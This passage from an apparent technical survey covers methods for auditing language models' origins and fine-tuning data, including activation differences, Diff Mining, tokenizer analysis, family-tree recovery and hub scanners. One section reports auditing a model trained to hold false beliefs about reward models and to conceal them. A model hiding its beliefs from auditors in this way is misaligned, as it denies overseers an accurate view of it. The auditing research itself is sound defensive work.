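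The noise baseline matters because some measures make almost any update look diffuse. In a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-0.5B, 97% of the update's singular values were at least 1% as large as the largest one, but for noise the figure was 99.6%. Stable rank separated the two clearly, at 0.097 for the fine-tune and 0.436 for noise. The earlier finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning produces almost full-rank differences also needs to be compared with noise.

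Falling below the noise baseline does not confirm descent, since the unrelated OLMo pair also fell far below it. A low stable rank also does not show that a model learned anything useful, because the lowest values came from models that Altaf had trained on Wikipedia articles with the words in random order.

Some weight differences are also too small to interpret. In the reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, 52% of the stored weights did not change, and only 3% of the singular values of the difference were larger than rounding alone could produce.

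### Differences in internal activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a fine-tuned model and its parent. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they computed

δⱼ = average of (hⱼ in the fine-tuned model − hⱼ in the parent)

Here *hⱼ* is the list of activations in the middle layer. Effects specific to one text tend to cancel in the average, but if fine-tuning has pushed the model towards one subject on every input, that effect remains.

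The researchers interpreted δⱼ in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a token, and recorded which tokens the model produced. They also added a multiple of δⱼ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. With this addition, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

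The study covered 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned invented facts from synthetic documents, and most of the others had learned harmful advice or a word-guessing game. An agent based on GPT-5 received these results, sent five prompts to both the original and fine-tuned models, and guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second language model, given the actual purpose, graded each guess from 1 to 5.

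| What the agent had | Broad purpose found (grade 2 or higher) | Details found (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and five prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

An auditor may still succeed with only a more distant ancestor of the fine-tuned model. For five sets of invented facts in two models, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the original pretrained model instead of the chat model it was fine-tuned from.

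The method fails on mixed training data. When the researchers added as much ordinary web text as fine-tuning text, no agent had an average grade above 2. Adding even a tenth as much web text weakened the traces considerably, and broad training for chat left little or no trace. An auditor who finds no trace therefore cannot conclude that there was no fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting, because a model trained on documents about one subject can reduce its error by always predicting that subject.

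An auditor can also correctly identify what a model learned but be wrong about its training data. One model acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The agent wrongly described it as fine-tuned on content about cats and pets, but got full marks because the grading scheme asked only for the preference.

### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the models' output scores instead, and can detect weaker traces. Their recommended settings give this procedure:

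1. The auditor runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first 30 positions, she records the score that each model gives every token in the vocabulary.
2. She subtracts the parent's scores from the fine-tuned model's and lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at that position.
3. She counts how often each token appears in the 30,000 lists, and keeps the 100 most frequent.

Suppose the parent gives "cake" a score of −4 after "The train leaves at", and the fine-tuned model gives it −1. Neither model is likely to output "cake", so their replies would not reveal this change, but a similar rise in many unrelated contexts would put the word on the final list. The method needs no access to activations, but the two models must use the same tokenizer.

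Kocher and colleagues tested the method on mixtures with up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. At every proportion, a language model rated more of the method's tokens as relevant than tokens from activation differences, and an agent made better guesses when it used the method's tokens.

They also tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and then to hide those beliefs. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. The researchers knew all 52 beliefs when they made these matches. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would have a subject to investigate but would not know what the model believed about it. Some matches are also broad enough to be coincidences, such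 as "Tech" with a belief about discussions of technology.

The choice of text affects what the method finds. One belief concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words appeared on the list when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

If a model learned several subjects, the auditor can use non-negative matrix factorisation to group tokens whose scores tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on invented facts about cakes and Python comments, this gave one group of baking words and another related to code. A third group consisted mostly of fragments in capital letters from headings in the training documents.

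### Choosing from a list of subjects

Identifying the subject of the training data is easier if the auditor has a short list of possibilities and can train a classifier on examples of each. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained 36 low-rank adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B on 18 datasets covering medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. Rane tested the classifier on adapters whose datasets were held out of its training, where guessing the subject would succeed 20% of the time.

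| Evidence | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the adapter's weights | 42% | 19–64% |
| Activations | 61% | 42–81% |
| Replies to 200 neutral prompts | 64% | 42–86% |

The result for weights could be due to chance, since its interval includes 20%. It also depended on the adapter's width. When Rane tested five adapters of width 64 with a classifier trained on adapters of width 16, the classifier labelled all five medical.

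Rane suggests that the weight statistics did poorly because they describe the strength of an update's main directions but not the directions. Altaf's results support this. On Qwen, updates from training on Wikipedia, code and instruction data had almost the same stable rank, but two runs on the same kind of data shared more of their main directions than runs on different kinds.

A classifier may also be able to estimate a model's whole training mixture. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network trained to do this from the weights of small language models. Its predictions were 25% closer to the true proportions, as measured by KL divergence, than those of earlier networks of this type. The paper describes the task as a small-scale, controlled proxy for the real problem. Applying the method to a commercial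 model would require many comparable models with known training data.

### Public texts that explain the weight change

Instead of naming a subject, an auditor can look for public texts that would have changed the parent in a similar way. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, call their method SELECT:

1. The auditor collects a large set of public texts. If the fine-tuned model is a classifier, she uses it to label them.
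2. For each text, she calculates how training on it would move the weights of the last layer, and compresses the result to 4,096 numbers.
3. She adds texts one at a time so that their combined movement points from the parent's weights towards the fine-tuned model's.

Because these movements change during training, she repeats the calculation at several points on a straight line between the two models.

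Choosing the texts with the best individual scores works badly because they tend to resemble one another. Suppose the weights moved in the direction (1, 1), and three texts would move them by (2, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 2). The first two have the highest individual scores and together give (4, 2), whose cosine with (1, 1) is 0.95. Replacing one of them with the third gives (2, 3) and a cosine of 0.98. The algorithm printed in the paper seems to add up the individual scores, which would select the highest-scoring texts again, so anyone repeating the work should check the published code.

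The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on news, encyclopedia entries or film reviews, then selected 1,000 texts from 10,000 Wikipedia passages. They measured success by training the parent model on the selected texts and testing the result.

| Classification task | Random passages | SELECT | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia) | 40% | 60% | 88% |
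| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDB) | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The selected texts were much better for training than random ones, but barely more similar to the real training texts. On AG News, an embedding-based measure of the distance to the real texts fell only from 1.11 to 1.07. In a separate check, it fell to 0.685 when the researchers replaced all the selected texts with real ones. Labels from the fine-tuned model also contributed to the accuracy, which helps explain why even random passages reached 66%.

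With Llama 3.2 3B, which the researchers fine-tuned on general web text, SELECT lowered the perplexity from 3.3 with random texts to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the original data. The similarity measures again barely changed.

The method depends on having suitable public texts. In another test, AG News accuracy was 79% with Wikipedia passages to choose from but 36% with short film reviews. The researchers also hid the real training texts among other public ones. Accuracy and distance both improved as the real texts' share of the collection rose, but neither shows what proportion of the selected texts were real. Each fine-tune used a single source, so it is unclear how well the method works on mixed training data.

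### The size of an adapter's training set

The weights of a low-rank adapter can also indicate how many examples its developer trained it on. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Stable Diffusion, an image-generation model. With the other training settings fixed, adapters trained on fewer images had larger singular values, probably because they overfitted faster.

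To use this, an auditor trains reference adapters on image sets of known sizes. For each layer of the suspect adapter, she finds the reference adapter with the most similar singular values and records the size of the image set it was trained on. The size recorded most often is the estimate.

| Possible numbers of images | Correct | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 69% | 0.36 images |
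| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 86% | 1.5 images |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 92% | 42 images |

The method can only return a size on the auditor's list, so it could not identify a set of 23 images. It also needs reference adapters made in much the same way as the suspect one. Flipping some training images horizontally reduced the accuracy for 1 to 50 images from 86% to 60%.

Salama and colleagues did not test language models. Altaf's experiments suggest that inferring dataset size from a language model's weights would be difficult, because the singular values of the model's update also depend on the kind of text and the amount of training. An auditor who did not know these could mistake their effects for a difference in dataset size.

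### What the order of a tokenizer's merges reveals

A tokenizer's merge list records the most frequent pair of tokens at each step, so it can provide clues about pretraining data even without a parent model. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the list to estimate how much of the tokenizer's training text was in each language or in code.

In an invented example, a tokenizer's training text contains only English and Python code. Its first three merges are "t" + "h", "s" + "e" and "th" + "e". The auditor takes equal amounts of English and Python, applies the merges in order, and counts pairs before each merge. The table shows the counts for the pair merged at each step and for the most informative alternative.

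| Merge | Winning pair (English, Python) | Rival (English, Python) | Implied share of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "t" + "h" (30, 8) | "s" + "e" (10, 24) | At least 44% |
| 2 | "s" + "e" (10, 24) | "th" + "e" (20, 5) | At most 66% |
| 3 | "th" + "e" (20, 5) | "r" + "e" (12, 15) | At least 56% |

If *a* is the share of English, the first merge requires 30a + 8(1 − a) ≥ 10a + 24(1 − a), so *a* is at least 44%. Together, the three merges limit the share of English to between 56% and 66%.

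A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each winning pair has many rivals. The general condition for the winning pair *m* at step *t* and every rival *p* is

Σ αᵢ cᵢ,ₘ⁽ᵗ⁾ ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ,ₚ⁽ᵗ⁾

Here αᵢ is the share of category *i*, and *c* is how often a pair occurs in the auditor's sample of that category. The auditor's samples differ from the developer's text, so usually no mixture satisfies every condition. A linear program finds the mixture that violates the conditions least.

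The typical error was about 0.015 percentage points on tokenizers trained on known mixtures of ten languages. It rose to about 1.7 points when the researchers used Wikipedia samples to analyse tokenizers trained on general web text. Distinguishing kinds of mainly English text, such as books and web pages, was also harder. The typical error was about 1.3 points, even with well-matched samples.

The researchers estimated that the tokenizer training data was 99% English for GPT-2, 63% code for GPT-3.5, 39% non-English text for GPT-4o, and 58% code for the early Claude models.

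These figures describe the tokenizer's training text, which may differ from the model's. If the developer reused an existing tokenizer, the figures describe text that someone else chose. Llama 3's tokenizer contains 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's and 27,744 new ones. The researchers therefore analysed only the new merges, and estimated that the text used to learn them was 48% non-English and 30% code. The 48% is not an estimate of the non-English share of Llama 3's own training data, which Meta had reported as more than 5%. Meta may have chosen the tokenizer's text to handle other languages better.

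The first Llama model has a similar mismatch. Meta reported that 4.5% of the model's training data was books and 82% came from two web collections, but the estimates for its tokenizer's training data were 23% books and 11% web text. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on different text. However, they estimated at least 7% books for every tokenizer they studied, including 15% for GPT-2, whose developers did not deliberately include books. Part of the estimate for books may therefore come from differences between the auditor's samples and the real data. The estimates for languages are more reliable.

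### A topic, similar texts or the actual texts

Activation differences and Diff Mining can support the claim that fine-tuning made a model favour words about baking, for example. This does not establish that the training texts were about baking, as the example of the cat-loving model shows. When an auditor adds an activation difference, the model may generate text that resembles the training data in subject and format, but this text is newly generated rather than recovered from the data.

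SELECT finds texts that have a similar effect in training. These texts may be useful for building a comparable model, but selecting a text is not evidence that the developer used it. In the main tests, none of the candidate passages came from the real training data.

Recovering the actual texts is a different problem, and the weights may have room to store them. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of 3.95 bits per weight for full fine-tuning. At that rate, a model with one billion weights could hold about 490 megabytes, more than many fine-tuning datasets contain. This is an upper limit on what training can store. To extract the texts, an auditor still needs the model to reproduce a long passage word for word.

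Otherwise, she can use a recovered topic to find candidate datasets, then test them with membership or dataset inference. If she tests texts chosen by SELECT, the comparison texts must go through the same selection and come from a collection that the developer could not have used. SELECT picks texts that fit the weight change, so its choices could score higher than unselected texts, as training data would, even if the developer never used them.

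## Auditing a public hub and reporting the result

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. By November 23 it had 3,265,679, of which 441,895 were labeled for text generation, Ritch reports. An auditor searching a collection this size for hidden derivatives has no particular suspect, so she has to compare many models with many possible parents.

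The documentation gives her little help. The figure of over 60% of models without documented parentage comes from *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024), which examined more than 800,000 models. About 36% had no model card, and a language model found nothing useful about a parent in about 35% of the remaining cards. Together, these groups make up slightly less than 60% of all models, but the true share without a documented parent is higher because many cards name only the original base model. After reading 500 cards, the researchers estimated that at most about a fifth of all models had a card naming their immediate parent.

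Some documented parents have also disappeared. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found that 1,612 of 33,870 parent models were no longer on the hub. One of them, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, still had 3,038 references pointing to it.

### Rebuilding a family tree from weights

MoTHer, the method that Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen introduced, takes a set of models and works out their family trees from the weights in three steps:

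1. Compute the distance between the weights of every pair of models, and group models that are close together into families.
2. Within each family, use a statistic called kurtosis to guess which model in each pair came first.
3. Choose the parent-to-child links with the lowest total cost, giving every model except the root exactly one parent. A link costs the distance between its two models, plus a penalty if it contradicts the guess from step 2.

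Kurtosis measures how extreme a matrix's largest weights are compared with the rest:

k = average of (w − w̄)⁴ / (average of (w − w̄)²)²

Here *w* is a weight and w̄ is the mean weight. Kurtosis is 3 for normally distributed weights and higher when more of the weights are extreme. The paper reports that kurtosis rises during general pretraining and falls during fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model should have lower kurtosis than its parent.

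In an invented example, the distance is 2 between models A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2.2 between A and C. The tree with the smallest total distance links A to B and B to C. Its total is 3 whichever model is the root, so distance alone cannot identify the root. If the kurtosis is 3.9 for A, 3.6 for B and 3.5 for C, the best tree runs from A to B to C.

The researchers tested MoTHer on collections of 105 image-recognition models from five families, which they had fine-tuned themselves. It placed 94% of the links correctly for full fine-tuning, 96% for low-rank adapters of equal width, 100% for adapters of varying width, and 83% in a collection that mixed adapters with full fine-tuning. For the adapters, it used the rank of the difference between two models instead of the ordinary distance.

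These tests were easier than a real audit because the researchers gave MoTHer the number of families and the kind of training each model had received. Kurtosis rises when a developer continues general pretraining, so the rule has to be reversed. The researchers reversed it for five versions of Stable Diffusion, and MoTHer got three of the four links right.

MoTHer did much worse on another set of vision models, described in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (Falk, Meynent and colleagues, 2025). Each test used ten pretrained models with 12 descendants each. When the descendants were successive checkpoints of one fine-tuning run, MoTHer found 98 of the 120 true links, for an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of true links found. MoTHer found only 9 to 11 links when the runs differed in random seed, learning rate or final layer, and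 none when they differed in training algorithm.

The method's reported accuracy was still 98.6% in that last test, because accuracy counts every pair correctly left unlinked, and almost all of the nearly 17,000 possible links are absent. An auditor choosing between methods should therefore look at how many of the true links each one found.

### Working out which model is the parent

The direction of descent matters in practice because, as Ogawa and colleagues point out, a vulnerability passes from parent to child but not back. Similarity scores alone cannot show which model is the parent.

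Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, use a third model from the same family to find the direction. For a parent and child A and B, and a third model W, the auditor computes

C(A; B, W) = cos(B − A, W − A)

This measures whether B and W lie in the same direction from A. She then computes the same quantity starting from B. The model with the lower value is the likely parent.

Suppose a parent model has weights (0, 0) and its two children have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the two children are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The directions from the first child to the parent, (−1, 0), and to the other child, (−1, 1), have a cosine of 0.71. The method works because separate fine-tunes usually move away from their parent in unrelated directions, so the parent and the other child lie in similar directions from either child.

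In a test on 176 language models from 16 families, the method chose the right parent in 95.3% of decisions. The parent labels came from Hugging Face metadata, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in those labels.

The choice of the third model can reverse the answer. If W descends from the suspected child, with weights of (1, 1) in the example, the cosine is 0.71 from the parent and 0 from the child, so the method wrongly identifies the child as the parent. The answer can also reverse if the child has barely changed. When its change is only a tenth as large as W's, a correlation above 0.05 between the two changes reverses the result. An auditor should therefore repeat the test with several third models whose origins are well documented.

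Upload dates can help identify which of two related models is the parent. For the Model Atlas, a map of the hub's family trees, Horwitz and colleagues examined over 400,000 documented parent-child pairs and found that the parent had the earlier date in 99.73% of them. But most of these parents were public before anyone could fine-tune them, so the earlier date is much weaker evidence in a dispute over an original that leaked or came out late.

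### Trees of real hub models

The Atlas paper reports that models on the hub break several of MoTHer's assumptions. A merge has more than one parent, so a family is not always a tree. Many repositories contain exact duplicates or quantised copies, which are about as close to every relative as the original is, so distance cannot show whether the original or a copy is a model's parent.

They therefore added rules based on how people use the hub. Their method treats duplicates and quantised copies as models without children, which was true of 99.41% of the documented quantised models. It usually places older models above newer ones. It also distinguishes between successive checkpoints of one run, where each model is the parent of the next, and separate fine-tunes of one parent. For merges, it uses the documented parents where it can. The table shows the share of links each method recovered correctly.

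| Family | MoTHer | Model Atlas method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 51% | 85% |

Without the rule for quantised copies, the result for Llama fell from 80% to 37%, so the method depends heavily on uploaders behaving as usual. The researchers also checked the method's answers against documented relationships, and uploaders who hide a model's origin may behave differently.

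Another 2026 study, by Chen and colleagues, sorts over 110 pairs of models into three groups instead of building trees. The groups are independent models, models from the same series and models with a shared base. Their Trace measure identifies a shared base reliably but is weaker at distinguishing same-series pairs from independent ones. The reported AUROC for that distinction was 0.85, which fell to 0.77 when Ritch reran the test. A same-series result is not evidence of descent, because developers often train each size of model separately.

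Trace gives almost the same score to all fine-tunes of one base, so Chen and colleagues added a measure called subspace alignment. It finds the 256 strongest directions in each matrix and measures how far the least aligned ones have rotated. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on an instruction dataset, alignment with the base was 0.976 after training on 10% of the data and 0.889 after training on all of it. Trace and three earlier measures stayed at 0.998 or higher. An auditor could use subspace alignment to estimate how far each fine-tune has moved from a shared base, but it cannot show which of two models was derived from the other.

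Ritch's distance measure, Spanner, works across different architectures. In a test on 117 models with documented ancestry, the better of two tree-building algorithms correctly separated 40 of 49 families, where a family is a model and all its documented descendants. Ritch also used Spanner to check 101 parents named on the hub and found two models that were as far from their stated parents as unrelated models would be. One has "0.5B" in its name while its stated parent has "1B", so pruning followed by long retraining might explain the distance.

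In other cases, the model was related to its stated parent but much closer to another model. Eight models listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent, but their weights differed from it by about 9.5% and from Qwen3-1.7B-Base by only 0.09%. The uploaders may have picked the wrong one of two similar names. Ritch does not claim the labels are definitely wrong.

Spanner condenses each model once and then compares the short summaries. Ritch estimates that Spanner would take 17 hours and cost $30 to compare all of the almost 500,000 pairs among 1,000 models of eight billion weights each. AWM, a method that compares attention weights, would take 86 days and cost about $3,700. Neither estimate includes downloading the models, which total roughly 16 terabytes.

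### The modelDNA scanner

Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA to avoid most of that download. It reads the file headers, then requests only short blocks of weights, at the same positions in any two models of the same shape. For a model with seven billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes. Scanning all 441,895 text-generation models one after another would still take about 20 months.

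The scanner compares a model with 37 base models using four signals:

- the standard deviation of the weights in each layer;
- the normalisation factors and biases;
- the cosine similarity of the sampled weights;
- the largest singular values of selected matrices.

A statistical model combines these into a score between 0 and 1, which determines one of eight verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
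| Exact copy | Same weights as a known model |
| Quantised copy | Same weights at lower precision |
| Fine-tune | Lightly changed derivative |
| Same lineage | More heavily changed derivative |
| Likely merge | Strong matches in two different families |
| Same family, unresolved | Suggestive match, or a tie between related bases |
| No match | No sufficiently similar base in the database |
| Insufficient | Too little usable data |

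The score must reach 0.90 for a positive verdict. Between 0.50 and 0.90, the tool abstains and reports an unresolved match. It also abstains if two bases from the same family score within 0.03 of each other, which can happen with the closely related versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B.

If a signal is unavailable, modelDNA fills in the average value for unrelated models, which makes a positive verdict less likely. Cisco's scanner, which has a database of about 150 base models, instead leaves the missing signal out and gives the others more weight. A pair of models with few usable signals can still score high, so an auditor who uses Cisco's scanner should report which signals went into the score.

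### What the benchmark results support

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on models whose developers had documented the parent. For all 13 derivatives, the true parent scored highest among eight candidates, and the lowest score for a true parent was 0.94. In 107 comparisons between unrelated models, the highest score was 0.66.

The researchers left two harder derivatives out of this count. The scanner cannot handle the added layers in SOLAR-10.7B, and it abstained on a quantised copy because it could not read the format fully. Even when it named the right parent, the scanner did not always give the right verdict. It called one light fine-tune a quantised copy, and it left AlphaMonarch-7B, a derivative of a merge, unresolved within its family.

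If the true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in 107 independent comparisons is (1 − p)¹⁰⁷. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.8%, so the result is compatible with any true rate up to roughly that level. By the same reasoning, 13 successes out of 13 are compatible with a detection rate as low as 79%.

However, the 107 comparisons were not independent, because they involved only 21 models. If one unusual model would cause errors in many of its comparisons, the effective number of trials is closer to 21, and the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 13%. Cisco's benchmark has the same uncertainty. Its tool misclassified four of 111 pairs, all apparently related models with greatly changed architectures. That leaves no errors among the 56 unrelated pairs, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 5% for such pairs.

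These rates are for a single comparison, but a scan compares each model with all 37 bases. If errors were independent, a scan with an error rate of 2.8% per comparison would wrongly flag about 65% of unrelated models. To wrongly flag only 1% of them, it would need an error rate of about 0.027% per comparison. Confirming a rate that low would take about 11,000 independent comparisons without an error. The benchmark result is encouraging, but it cannot show that the scanner is accurate enough to search the whole hub.

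The score is also not a measured probability. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the scoring formula to small artificial models, and they advise users to rely on the rankings and thresholds rather than the exact values.

### False matches in a large scan

Suppose an auditor scans 10,000 models that their developers describe as trained from scratch, and 100 of them are hidden derivatives. Her scanner detects 95% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. It flags 95 derivatives and 99 of the 9,900 unrelated models, so only 49% of its flags are correct. If only ten of the 10,000 models were hidden derivatives, about 9% of its flags would be correct.

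She can run a second test on the 194 flagged models. The table shows what happens if that test has the same error rates as the scanner.

| Second test | Derivatives still flagged | Unrelated models still flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Errors independent of the scanner's | 90 | 1 | 99% |
| Half of the scanner's false matches recur | 90 | 50 | 64% |

Errors in two tests on the same weights are seldom independent. For example, modelDNA computes its standard deviations and cosine similarities from the same sampled weights. Similar training recipes can raise both the standard-deviation score and the singular-value score of unrelated models. If an uploader put the wrong file in a repository, every test result will accurately describe that file instead of the model the repository names.

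A good second test should therefore measure something the scanner does not. The permutation-based tests by Zhu and colleagues are suitable because they detect a shared random initialization, not the effects of similar training. With a p-value threshold of one in a million, almost none of the 99 false matches should remain. These tests require downloading the full weights, but 194 models at 15 gigabytes each total about 3 terabytes, compared with 150 terabytes for all 10,000. Evidence from outside the weights, such as training logs or rare errors in the outputs, is even more independent of the scan.

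Deliberate evasion has defeated many published fingerprints, so a scan without a match does not clear a developer who had a reason to hide a model's origin.

### The contents of an audit report

An audit report should let someone else repeat the analysis and get the same numbers. It therefore has to identify each file by its repository name, version identifier, download date and hash. It should also give the number format and the versions of the software and reference database. If the auditor converted the files or skipped some tensors, she should say so.

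An auditor should state what prompted the investigation and how many models she searched, because a match with a parent she suspected in advance is stronger evidence than the best match among 1,000 candidates. She should also report every test she ran, including those that found nothing, and the thresholds she set before seeing the results.

The auditor next lists every pair of unrelated models used for comparison, with its score, and explains why those models are suitable. The auditor does the same for known derivatives. Reporting only the average score of the unrelated models is not enough, because a single high score among them may change the conclusion, as one did in the Solar dispute.

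The report should then discuss innocent explanations and the evidence for or against each. Ogawa and colleagues mention missing or incorrect entries and re-uploads by third parties. The two developers may also have started from the same public model, or one may have had private permission to use the other's weights. If the auditor cannot rule out an explanation, she should say what information would settle it.

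Before publishing, she should send the developer the findings, the code and the list of comparison models. Specific questions are more useful than a general request for comment. She can ask which weights training started from, whether early checkpoints and logs are available, and whether the uploaded file is the intended one. She should include the reply in the report and say which parts she could verify. If the developer does not answer, she should report this without treating it as evidence of copying.

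modelDNA's standard wording is that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" a named model. This is suitably cautious for a scan, but it has two weaknesses. It suggests a direction that the similarity scores cannot establish, and it sounds the same whether the evidence is moderate or overwhelming. An auditor can match the wording more closely to the evidence:

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
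|---|---|
| Same architecture and tokenizer; weights not compared | "B uses the same design and tokenizer as A." |
| Match in a scan; no further tests | "B should undergo a full comparison with A." |
| Higher similarity than in all 30 suitable unrelated pairs | "B resembles A more than the models in any of 30 unrelated pairs resemble each other." |
| Extremely small p-value from a test for a shared random start, which a second analyst has reproduced | "A and B almost certainly have a common starting point." |
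| The same result, plus dated checkpoints that lead from A to B | "B descends from A." |
| No match in the database | "The scan found no match among these 37 base models." |

The wording for a scan match belongs in the auditor's working notes, because publishing all 194 flags from the hypothetical scan would wrongly accuse 99 developers.

### Ancestry, direction, licence and intent

Weights can give extremely strong evidence that two models have a common ancestor. They sometimes also show which one descends from the other, for example if one is clearly a pruned copy, or if comparisons with several other models indicate the same parent. In other cases, establishing the direction of descent requires dated files, training records or an admission.

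Whether the developer breached a licence is a separate question. The auditor needs the terms that applied to the version the developer used. She also has to check whether the owner gave separate permission and whether the developer met the conditions, which may include giving credit somewhere other than the model card.

The hub often lacks licence information. In their Model Atlas work, Horwitz and colleagues found licence details for only 8% of models. They could guess a model's licence correctly 85% of the time from similar models with the same parent. Such a guess can help an auditor decide where to look, but it is not a sound basis for alleging a breach.

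Weights show even less about intent, because someone who conceals a model's parent can upload the same files as someone who forgets to fill in a field. IplanRIO, for example, admitted that Rio was a merge but blamed human error for the missing credit. Intent has to be inferred from people's actions, such as deleting a parent's name from the model card or continuing to deny a model's origin after seeing the evidence.
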